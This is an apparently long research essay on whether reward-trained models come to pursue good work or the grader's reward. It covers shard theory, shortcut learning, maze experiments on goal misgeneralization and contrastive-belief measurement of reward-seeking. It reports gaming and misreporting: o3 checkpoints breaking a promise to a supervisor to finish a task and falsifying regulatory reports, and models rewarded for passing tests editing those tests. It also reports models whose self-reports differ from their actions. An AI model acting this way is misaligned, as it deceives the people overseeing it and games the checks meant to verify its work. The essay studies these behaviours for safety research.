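Shard theory predicts that a model trained where what is good is also what is rewarded will acquire some drive towards each, and towards other things that accompanied them. Which drive guides its actions should depend on the situation, at least until the stronger drives settle into a stable balance. Udell names two rival views. One is that a single proxy, picked more or less at random, becomes the agent's value. An agent that pursued one proxy everywhere would support this view and count against shard theory. The other view is that reward is always the target.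 An agent that pursued its reward in unfamiliar settings, against all its earlier habits, would support that view.

Udell says the theory will probably turn out to be wrong. It has trouble explaining how people get better at learning from old mistakes. It also lacks a precise test for what counts as a single shard, which makes it too easy to explain any inconsistent behaviour by supposing that another shard was active. Turner's basic point does not depend on those details, but it establishes only that reward *need not* become the goal. If a model sometimes thinks about what its grader wants, and the thought leads to a high score, training will strengthen that thought like any other.

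### Why following the grader might pay

Developers now train a single model on many kinds of task. They may score its code with automatic tests, its conversation with human raters, and its mathematics with an answer key. A preference for short answers might raise the model's score on one kind of task and lower it on another. The more varied the tasks, the fewer motives score well on all of them. Two that do are trying to do good work and trying to work out what the grader will score highly. The second scores better wherever the grader makes mistakes.

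A toy calculation shows how a small advantage could add up. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the influence of a motive by the average reward it earns. Aiming at good work earns 0.95, and following the grader earns 0.99. If $w_n$ and $g_n$ are their influences after $n$ rounds, then

$$\frac{g_n}{w_n} = \frac{g_0}{w_0}\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^n$$

Even if following the grader starts with a thousandth of the influence, it overtakes after 168 rounds. With a better grader, under which good work earns 0.989, it takes nearly 7,000 rounds. If it starts with no influence, it never overtakes.

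Real training is more complicated than this formula, but the calculation shows that the argument works only if the model thinks about its grader at least occasionally, the grader makes mistakes the model can exploit, and training goes on long enough. Thinking about the grader also takes effort, which is wasted on tasks where honest work already gets full marks. A model that scores well for the sake of some other aim would have the same advantage, a possibility that Mallen and Shlegeris's selection model allows for.

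If the argument is right, a model's choices should change when its beliefs about the grader change. A model told that the grader prefers a fast fix to a correct one should write the fast fix, even if it knows the user wants the correct one. This tendency should get stronger with more varied reward training. It would count against the argument if models went through a great deal of such training, noticed tricks they expected to earn reward, and still declined to use them.

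### Simpler and broader values

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* is more about how values change each other. He uses the term for the process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as other people and comes to see most of them as ways of increasing welfare. Simplicity favors such changes, but conservatism, Ngo's term for the tendency to preserve existing values, works against them.

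Either part of a split value concept could go on guiding action, depending on which values the model already has. A model that values obedience and human morality might combine them into the value of doing what people would want under ideal conditions. One that values obedience and appearing trustworthy might combine those into the value of getting high reward. Ngo admits that the result is hard to predict or detect.

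Ngo gives a reason to doubt that reward would guide the model's actions for long. Getting high reward is a simple goal during training, but it is unclear what it means once nobody is scoring the model. He compares it to asking what evolution would have wanted for the future of humanity. Further systematization should therefore push the model towards values that apply whether or not anyone is scoring it.

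Paul Christiano suggests that a model could care about the reward it would get if the present episode were used for training. Ngo replies that this condition is messy, because developers might train several versions of the model on different episodes, or the model's own actions might affect which episodes they use. A model with strong evidence that it was not in training would also have to work out what to do in the unlikely case that it was. I don't find this decisive, since a goal can be messy in rare cases and still work in common ones. A model might just keep doing what would have scored well in training.

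Ngo's account implies that a model's separate values should give way to fewer, more general ones as it becomes more capable. A capable model that still had many separate values would be evidence against the account, as would one that kept pursuing reward long after its training had ended. But Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. For example, a model that values resources in general may come to value only money if it is trained further only where money is the one resource available. Both processes seem plausible, but until someone can predict which will be stronger, the account is compatible with almost any outcome.

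### What language models know before any reward

The baby in shard theory's example starts with no concept of lollipops, and the CoinRun agent started with no concept of coins, so both had to form their concepts while reward was shaping their behaviour. A language model can form concepts before that, because it is first trained to predict human text, a stage called pretraining.

Pretraining text is full of cases where what is good conflicts with what is rewarded. A student cheats and gets the top mark, or an employee reports a fraud and loses her job. Tracking both what the characters deserve and what they get helps a model predict how such a story continues. The headteacher who hands over the prize doesn't know about the cheating, but the student's friend does, so they will say different things. A model that used a single concept for good and rewarded would predict their words badly. Pretraining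 therefore strongly favors learning to distinguish the two before developers reward the model for anything.

Children can learn about harm firsthand, but a language model learns about it from other people's descriptions. The model can understand in detail why cheating is wrong before it has made any choice that this understanding could guide.

This makes separation in motivation the more pressing question for language models. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes an AI's capability to extend human concepts as people would from its disposition to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability more or less by default, and is more worried about the disposition. For example, an AI might predict exactly how people would judge a new form of manipulation but have no motivation to act on that judgment.

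Pretraining could help with the disposition as well. Armstrong suspects that a system with a good model of the world can find the ordinary human meaning of a goal fairly easily. When a system learns from videos of happy people, the hypothesis that best fits its reward is always that it should produce more such videos. But the idea that there are real people who are sometimes happy fits almost as well, and much more naturally than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong says he strongly believes this but has not proved it. If he is right, reward training might attach to a concept of the good that the model already has, instead of building a crude substitute.

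The same text also describes graders, exams and ways of gaming them, and some of it discusses how AI systems exploit their rewards. A model can therefore start reward training with a usable concept of its grader too. In the toy calculation, this gives the grader concept a small starting influence instead of none.

A learner can also know a distinction in general and fail to apply it in a particular case. Even adults who understand density can be slow to use it. Similarly, a model that can explain why passing a test differs from solving a problem may not consider the difference while editing a test file. If it then rewrites the test, neither concept may have guided that action, even though the model has both.

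## Which of two goals that coincide in training does an agent learn?

An agent that has learned to reach a red cross may be looking for red things, for crosses, or only for red crosses. Its training score is the same in all three cases. Similarly, a model trained where good work always earns the reward could be pursuing the good work or the reward. This is hard to study in a large language model because few researchers can rerun its whole training with one thing changed. Researchers can do this with small networks in simple mazes, where they vary how often two goals conflict, how easy each is to detect, and which came first.

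### A model with two weights

The smallest useful example has only two adjustable numbers. Each training example has an intended feature $x_1$ and a proxy feature $x_2$. Each feature is +1 half the time and −1 otherwise, and the two agree except in a share $p$ of the examples. The right answer always equals $x_1$. The model's output is

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the average squared error fastest.

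When the features agree, the size of the output depends on the sum of the weights. When they conflict, it depends on the difference. With a suitable unit for the amount of training $t$, these grow as

$$w_1 + w_2 = 1 - e^{-(2-2p)t}, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = 1 - e^{-2pt}$$

Both end at 1, which means that the weights end at (1, 0) and the model uses only the intended feature. But the speeds are in the ratio $(2-2p)$ to $2p$. If the features conflict in 1% of cases, that is 99 to 1. The sum is nearly 1 while the difference is still nearly 0, so the weights first approach (0.5, 0.5) and only later (1, 0). Here are the figures for $p = 0.01$ and steps of size 0.1:

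| Training steps | Weight on intended feature | Weight on proxy | Output when both features are +1 | Output when intended is +1 and proxy is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After 30 steps the average squared error has fallen by 99%, so training appears complete. At that point the model in effect uses only the average of the two features, which is as close as such a small model can come to an undifferentiated concept.

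Now suppose that in conflict cases the right answer follows the proxy. The sum of the weights grows exactly as before, but the difference approaches −1, so the weights end at (0, 1). After ten steps, the weights in the two versions of the model differ by only about 0.02, but longer training moves them to opposite extremes.

If the features never conflict, the difference between the weights stays at zero. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the training data perfectly, so the outcome depends on other things, such as the strength of each feature. Suppose the proxy takes the values +2 and −2 while the intended feature keeps +1 and −1. Each step then changes the proxy's weight twice as much, and that weight is multiplied by a value twice as large, so the proxy's contribution to the output grows four times as fast. Training stops when the intended feature contributes 0.2 of the output and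 the proxy 0.8. If the two later conflict, with the intended feature positive and the proxy negative, the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which has the proxy's sign.

The initial weights also affect which goal the model learns. A model that starts with weights (1, 0) makes no errors on this data, so it learns nothing about the proxy, however strong the proxy is.

When the proxy is twice as strong as the intended feature and the two conflict in 1% of cases, the model follows the proxy for roughly the first 150 steps, then switches to the intended feature. So even a few conflict cases can overcome a difference in strength, as long as training continues.

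### Where real networks differ

Real networks differ from this simplified example in several ways. One is that the example supplies the right answer every time, while reinforcement learning only scores what the agent tried. An agent that never tries the proxy's route therefore cannot learn that the route leads to reward.

Real networks also need not blend two rules. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, that learned to turn English statements into yes/no questions. They could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and both rules gave the same result on the training sentences. The rules differ on a sentence like "the dog that has barked will sleep", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "has the dog that barked will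 sleep?" All the networks did very well on sentences like those in training. On sentences that separated the rules, they fell into two groups, each following one rule fairly consistently, whereas a linear model with weights of (0.5, 0.5) would have favored neither.

Networks may also keep a proxy they no longer need. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one setup, the right answer depended on whether ten of the positions held an odd or an even number of −1s. The proxy was the same rule applied to four other positions, which made it much easier to learn. The networks developed largely separate groups of neurons for the intended rule and the proxy. When the two usually agreed, the proxy's neurons stayed active even after the network had mastered the intended rule, but when they agreed only about 60% of the time, the network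 partly forgot the proxy.

In other respects the networks behaved like the linear example. Even when the features agreed in 99% of examples, the networks eventually learned the intended rule perfectly, though much more slowly. Qiu and colleagues attribute the delay to the network making large errors only when the features disagree, once it has learned the proxy. Under simplifying assumptions, the push towards the intended rule shrinks to a fraction $4p(1-p)$ of what it would be if the features were unrelated, which is about 4% at $p = 0.01$.

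But a network doesn't always learn one feature before the other. When it could learn the rules piece by piece, it picked up both features at the same time. A developer who assumes that everything a network learns early is a proxy and everything it learns late is intended will sometimes be wrong.

### Predictivity and availability

A network may use the less reliable of two features. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished two properties that influence which feature it uses. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. They generated artificial data in which they could set each property separately, and compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data.

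The intended feature gave the right answer 90% of the time, while a proxy gave it only 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong in the input. The networks were biased towards the proxy, and deeper networks were more biased. Another experiment used images containing a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape indicating the answer. A standard image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable guide.

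Linear models were nearly unbiased in these experiments, unlike in the example above, where the proxy supplied 80% of the output. The two features in that example always agreed. In Hermann and colleagues' data they sometimes disagreed, so there was one best set of weights for a linear model to find. Networks with nonlinear layers departed from the best classifier on the same data.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, extend this work with a tool called the neural tangent kernel. For any two examples, the kernel measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Mathematicians can break the kernel down into patterns across the training data, each with a number $\lambda_i$. In a very wide network, the error along pattern $i$ shrinks in proportion to

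$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The two-weight model is a small case of this. Its patterns are agreement and conflict, and their numbers are $2-2p$ and $2p$.

For linear networks, Lim and colleagues prove that features shared by larger groups of training examples have larger values of $\lambda$, so the network learns them sooner. They also prove that such features can keep more influence after training, because examples within a group vary. The earlier theory assumed very little variation. With realistic variation, even the best-fitting linear model may rely on a shortcut.

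They then measured availability in photographs. One set shows waterbirds and landbirds, with 95% of each against the matching background. The researchers used a network's mistakes to work out which labels it had learned. These shortcut labels were less accurate than the true ones, but they were more available, meaning they aligned better with the patterns the network learns fastest. The main finding is this higher availability, since the labels were chosen to match the network's predictions and that match was expected. However, the measure can miss one shortcut when a stronger one is present.

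*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) supports the claim about speed by proving, for a simplified network, that a sufficiently common and strong proxy grows faster than the intended feature early in training. But the data don't determine everything. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the right answer. The networks relied less on colour when each update used fewer examples, and more on colour when the images were noisy. Their theory assumes that separate groups of neurons for colour and shape already exist, so it explains which group grows but not why there are two groups.

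In a programming task, it may be much easier for a model to tell whether code passes the tests than whether it works. The model can read the tests, or run them and see a result within seconds. To judge whether the code will serve its users, it may have to imagine inputs that nobody tested. The model could therefore come to rely on the tests even if they are a worse guide to quality.

### Coloured shapes in a maze

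These experiments all concern labels. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked a similar question about agents that move around and pursue things. They generated eight-by-eight mazes and placed an agent and a goal object in each. The agent saw the maze as an image. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each move that didn't reach it. An episode ended after 200 moves if the agent had not reached the goal.

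The 12 goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The researchers trained one agent on each object. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in the main analysis. They also trained other agents in mazes with a second object that earned no reward, which brought the total to 298.

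Training did not distinguish between colour and shape for an agent whose goal was a red cross. The researchers tested what the agent had learned by putting it in mazes with two objects and recording which it reached first. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

Training had not rewarded agents for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects, so Brown and Young tested whether they did. For each agent, they scored every object using the Elo system that ranks chess players. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of these pairs, excluding near-ties. A simple ranking therefore described most of an agent's choices, including those between objects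 it had never seen.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, as earlier research on this kind of image network would suggest. But the effect depended on the particular shape and colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of all, possibly because the maze walls were also black.

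Agents trained in two stages generally kept pursuing their goals from the first stage. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue things and diamonds, although neither had brought any reward in the second stage.

Learning one goal could also keep an agent from fully learning a later one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Agents usually scored badly at first when the goal changed, but some did not, because the new goal had a feature they were already pursuing. These scores suggest that an agent that already went to red things would reach a red cross without caring about its shape, so reward would do little to make it value crosses. The model with starting weights of (1, 0) ignored its proxy for the same reason.

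The order of the goals should therefore matter when they share a feature, and it did. Agents were often much less likely to value crosses if the cross was in the second goal rather than the first. When the goals had no features in common, reversing their order made little difference.

### Predicting what an agent will value

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers in place of the 4.8 million in the agent's network.

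1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross.
2. Calculate the object's value to the agent as $v = \phi \cdot S w$. Here $w$ holds the ten numbers that change during the simulated training. The grid of numbers $S$, called the saliency matrix, sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.
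3. Turn the value into a probability of reaching the goal, $\pi = e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$.
4. Adjust $w$ in small steps to increase $\pi + \tau h(\pi)$. The first term rewards success. The second, in which $h$ measures how uncertain the outcome is, stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Without a second object in the maze, $w$ moves only in the direction $S^T\phi$, and it stops when $v = 1/\tau$.
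5. If there is another stage of training, start it with the $w$ that the last one produced.
6. To predict a choice between two objects, compare their values with each other and with zero, which stands for reaching neither.

The researchers fitted $S$, $\tau$ and a starting value for $w$, 57 numbers in total, to the agents' observed choices. All 298 agents share these numbers, and everything else comes from the simulation.

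A simplified version shows how the method produces persistence and blocking. In this version, all features are equally easy to learn, values start at zero, and each stage ends when the goal's colour and shape have a combined value of 1.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
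| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the second row, blue and diamond keep their values because the second stage doesn't train them. In the third row, red is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins. That leaves only 0.5 of the red cross's value to be learned, which red and cross share equally, so cross gets 0.25, half of what it would have had from the second stage alone.

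The fitted numbers also account for the difference between the agents trained on a red cross and those trained on a red diamond. The learning strength is about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. If values start at zero, a red cross would get about two thirds of its value from its shape, while a red diamond would get slightly more than half from its colour. Training on diamonds also raises the predicted value of circles, a shape that no agent encountered in training.

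With near-ties again excluded, the method predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% after the researchers also excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.28% on the first measure, so the earlier stage also affected preferences. A version that used both goals but not their order scored 87.10%. Order therefore has a real effect, but it explains only a small part of what these agents preferred. When fitted to agents with one stage of training, the method could also predict the preferences of agents with two, with about half the error of random guessing.

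Brown and Young trained one agent for each combination of training conditions, using the same type of network and algorithm for all of them. They also assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. This assumption suits coloured shapes but may not suit goals such as honesty, whose value may depend on the circumstances. Their agents chose between two features of an object, and none had the option of pursuing reward itself.

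### When a means becomes an end

Two goals can also coincide because one leads to the other. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell the difference may serve more vegetables to someone who would prefer a healthier ice cream.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* how this confusion can get into a reward function. Developers who can't write down what they want often show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more good things, but they may prefer the one that leaves the agent better placed for what comes next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single moves this way, then with enough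 data the method will treat a situation's prospects as its reward.

They use an example with three places to show how much harm this can do. An agent starts in an ordinary place, where it spends most of its time and gets no reward. From there it can reach a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per visit. The stepping stone leads to the real goal, which gives a large reward and returns the agent to the start. Suppose the goal gives 100 points and the agent gets from the start to the stepping stone only once in 100 tries. A full trip then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step.

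Suppose that the learned reward gives the stepping stone 5 points because it leads somewhere good. A full trip then earns 105 points of learned reward in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there forever and lose one point of true reward at every step, which is the worst possible result. The general theorem is that this happens for any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to get back to.

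Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a character must get past a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent with a reward learned from human judgments, and the agent stayed on the ladder's top rung indefinitely. It could collect the learned reward for the top rung over and over, whereas getting the key would have completed the level and ended the game, leaving no further reward to collect.

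The theorem covers only the three-place example. Marklund and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that the same problem arises wherever the best outcomes are hard to repeat and some promising but unrewarding situation is easy to stay in. They imagine an AI therapist that keeps giving patients with compulsive habits easy exercises and never moves on to the harder ones that would cure them.

The red-cross agents could learn the wrong goal even though their reward was correct. Here the agent learns its reward perfectly, but the reward does not distinguish a means from an end, so more training would keep the agent on its ladder.

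### The conditions that decide between two goals

Conflict cases can separate two goals only if training includes them. In the two-weight model with conflicts in 1% of cases, the output in a conflict case takes about 1,150 steps to get 90% of the way to the right answer. With conflicts in 0.01% of cases, it takes about 115,000 steps. Developers can search for such cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, favours training that minimises an agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score on any level.

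Adding training cases where the two goals conflict helps only if the reward in those cases favours the intended goal, as it did when researchers moved a few coins from their usual place in CoinRun. A developer therefore needs to know how the grader scores such cases before adding more of them.

How easy each goal is to learn, and which one the agent learned first, matter most when the goals never conflict in training, because more training on the same kind of case may then never correct a wrong goal. When the goals do sometimes conflict, these two factors mainly affect how long the wrong goal lasts, though training may end before it is corrected.

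The order in which a language model learns its goals could help developers. If a model already cares about doing good work when reward training begins, and good work earns full marks, reward training has little left to teach it. The existing value might then block the model from starting to care about the grader, as red blocked the cross in the maze experiments. This blocking would be weaker wherever the grader makes mistakes. The maze experiments make it plausible, but those agents started from random weights and had no prior knowledge of crosses, whereas language models have already read about graders.

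## How can behaviour show whether a model follows the good or the rewarded?

If a set of tests passes only correct code, a model that tries to write working code and a model that tries to satisfy the grader will produce much the same program. Asking the model what it cares about does not help much, since a grader may well reward the answer "my users".

To tell the two models apart, researchers need conflict cases, like the steel block paired with a heavier piece of aluminium in the experiments on weight and density.

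### From steel blocks to computer programs

Smith and colleagues inferred whether a child had one concept of heaviness or two from how the child used each component. Their tests suggest a procedure for the model that writes programs:

1. Check that neither component is missing. Show the model a broken program that passes its tests. Ask what score it will get, and whether its users will be satisfied.
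2. Find situations in which the model uses one component alone. It might consistently predict scores when forecasting a programming contest, and consistently judge quality when reviewing code that nobody will mark.
3. Look for unsystematic mixing. Repeat the same conflict case with different wording and after different tasks, because an earlier task changed how some children judged heaviness.
4. Ask how the two are related. A model with two concepts should be able to explain when a high score is poor evidence of good work, and apply the explanation to a new case.
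5. Make the model choose. Change what the grader rewards and what the user wants, and see which change alters the model's behaviour.

The experiments on children had no equivalent of the fifth step, but a model could pass the first four and still rewrite the tests. The results might fall into these patterns:

| Judgments and explanations | Choices in conflict cases | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
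| Each component used alone, and related correctly | Follow the intended value | Two concepts, and the intended value governs |
| The same | Follow the grader | Two concepts, and reward governs |
| The same | Change with wording or the previous task | Two concepts, but neither governs consistently |
| The same | Respond to neither | Something else governs, such as a habit |
| Both components mixed, with no stated relation | No consistent direction | One undifferentiated concept |
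| One component never appears | Follow the other, or a habit | One of the concepts is missing |

A model might also follow a grader when its only goal is working code, because it treats the tests as good evidence that the code works. Such a model should stop following the tests once it learns that they are wrong about the current program, while a model whose goal is a high score should keep following them.

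Current language models would probably do well on the first and fourth steps, because their training data contains so much about exams and cheating. The fifth step is harder to carry out, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure it by changing those beliefs and observing how much the model's behaviour changes.

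By this definition, the boat that circled for points was not reward-seeking, since nothing suggests that it represented a grader. A model can also be reward-seeking in one setting and not in another. For example, it might reason about graders when writing code and about the user's feelings in conversation.

### Why not just tell the model what the grader rewards?

The simplest conflict case puts an instruction and a conflicting reward in the same prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, describes a prompt in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 4.

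*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports a series of tests like this. A checkpoint from late in o3's reinforcement learning followed the reward hint more often than an early checkpoint or the finished o3 did. Rewording the instructions did not remove the difference. The late checkpoint also followed hints written in a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, which it had to decode by reasoning. This makes it less likely that the model was just reacting to a conspicuous word.

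A prompt in which a user and a grader openly disagree looks like a test. A model that detects this may give the answer it predicts the testers would approve of. That answer would be weak evidence of how the model treats graders elsewhere.

Højmark and colleagues also used this method, giving models short programming tasks with statements about which coding style the grader rewarded and which another party preferred. Both o3 checkpoints tended to favour the style the grader rewarded, but the late checkpoint's preference was not consistently stronger. When the statements were in the user's message, the gap between grader and company leadership was 50 percentage points for the early checkpoint and 48 for the late one. When they were elsewhere in the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

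The researchers attribute this mainly to the late checkpoint's greater tendency to reason about what a task is testing. That checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink any gap. Their reasoning is somewhat risky because they expected reward-seeking to grow during training and distrusted a measurement that did not show it. Their preferred method therefore needs support from cases where the right answer is known.

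### Two copies with opposite beliefs

That method, synthetic document finetuning, changes what a model believes by training it further on invented documents that treat the belief as true. The documents included style guides, training manuals and transcripts of company meetings. They described what a grader or another party preferred, but never showed an AI model acting on the preference, because the model being trained might have copied that behaviour.

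The researchers began with three choices of programming style that don't affect whether code works: whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or a longer loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch errors or stop when one occurs.

The researchers first taught each model about one party at a time, which did not work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that a fictional European Union law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote comprehensions to please the leadership. The researchers call this belief transfer. The innocent explanation works the same way, since a model that cares only about users could use a grader's preference to infer what users want.

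They therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. Each belief came with about 4,600 documents, so that neither party got more attention. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy writes comprehensions, the measurement is

$$R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops}) - R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions})$$

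A model that always followed the grader would score 100 percentage points, and one that always followed users would score −100. A general preference for comprehensions affects both copies and mostly cancels out.

A simple model shows what the gap can and cannot reveal. Let $P$ be the probability of a comprehension, and suppose that

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b + gG + dD$$

Here $G$ is +1 if the grader rewards comprehensions and −1 if it rewards loops, and $D$ does the same for the users' preference. The numbers $g$ and $d$ are the strengths of the two influences, and $b$ is the model's own inclination. The first copy has $G=1$ and $D=-1$, and the second has the reverse. Subtracting one from the other gives

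$$(b+g-d)-(b-g+d) = 2(g-d)$$

A large gap means the grader has much more influence than the users. A gap of zero could mean that both have strong and equal influence, or that neither has any. Training another pair of copies in which the grader and the users agree would help distinguish these cases, because comparing those copies gives $2(g+d)$.

### Can the method find an aim that researchers put there?

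Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. They trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they put the model in tasks where the three parties disagreed, told it which one to favour, and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning to present the preference as its own, and trained it on the results.

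On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points when choosing between comprehensions and loops. Results for the three style choices also tended to agree, so the method was probably not just picking up a quirk of one of them.

The results were less convincing for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader over users on three other sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b had leaned further that way, so the training seems to have shifted the model's preference towards users without fully reversing it. This means the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing which party has the most influence overall.

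These models also show why it is risky to rely on a model's reports about itself. When researchers asked which party they served, the models serving the grader named it in 99% of answers, but they acted for it only 67% of the time in new tasks like those from their training. The corresponding figures were 82% and 72% for users, and 94% and 70% for leadership.

A model's aim can affect its answers to factual questions. After training on documents saying that EU law required comprehensions and the leadership preferred loops, the version that served the leadership almost always gave the leadership's preference correctly, but it gave the law's requirement correctly only 27% of the time. In a more detailed repeat of the test, in 18% of its answers about the law, the model recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's to please the leadership. When the researchers trained it on only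 the documents about the law, it answered correctly every time. Confusion in the first four steps of the procedure could therefore come from a motive rather than a missing or undivided concept.

### A promise to a supervisor

The researchers then applied the method to checkpoints of o3 taken during capability training, before any safety training, this time with documents about honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

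Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only with a restricted tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It could keep the promise and fail, or break the promise and finish. Over about 300 runs in each condition, the copies broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
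|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late checkpoint had acted from honesty, both of its rates should have been low. A habit of finishing tasks would have made both high, and loyalty to the leadership would have reversed them. The 9% is as informative as the 87%, because those copies mostly kept their promise when they believed the leadership wanted them to break it. Someone who saw only those runs might have concluded that the model valued honesty.

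A gap of 78 points would also be hard to explain if the model had a single concept of "what is wanted here" that covered both the grader's rewards and the developers' wishes. Each copy would have read equal amounts of text implying that honesty is wanted and that finishing is wanted, so the two copies would have learned much the same thing and should have behaved alike. A large gap in a consistent direction suggests that the late checkpoint already distinguished what the grader rewards from what the developers want, and that reward governed its choice.

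The early checkpoint's gap of 16 points is harder to interpret. It could reflect one concept that had only partly split, or two concepts with nearly equal influence. But when the researchers asked directly which party preferred which coding style, the early checkpoint answered about as accurately as the late one, so it could already distinguish the grader's preferences from other people's. Training seems to have mostly changed the model's motivation, giving the grader more influence over its choices.

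This interpretation is weakened by the fact that what a company's leadership wants is not the same as what is good. The model could have ignored the leadership because it had its own view of honesty, but that would not explain why its honesty depended so heavily on the grader. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one in a second task, where the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying regulatory reports.

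### Did the grader's influence really grow?

The tests of programming style support the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues compared four o3 checkpoints on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to any party in the documents.

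The growth was clear on the short programming tasks and the promise task, but mixed on longer programming exercises. On tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. The researchers do not know why.

The average gap may have grown simply because the late checkpoint's reasoning referred to the documents more often. On ten of the sets of tasks, even among the runs with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned what the documents described rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only runs that recalled the preferences correctly, but this is not a strong check because it left very few runs from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% on each of those ten sets.

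The reasoning also contained far more references to the grader's preferences than to anyone else's. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader rewarded single quotation marks, apparently without considering the leadership's preference for double ones. Such a model is sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, but it hasn't weighed the two preferences against each other. In another example, from the promise task, it recalled what both parties wanted and broke the promise anyway. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how common each kind of reasoning is.

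### Models that learned to cheat on tests

Redwood Research had separately trained two models to reward hack on programming tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the tests. Such training doesn't necessarily make a model reward-seeking, since the model could learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the grader.

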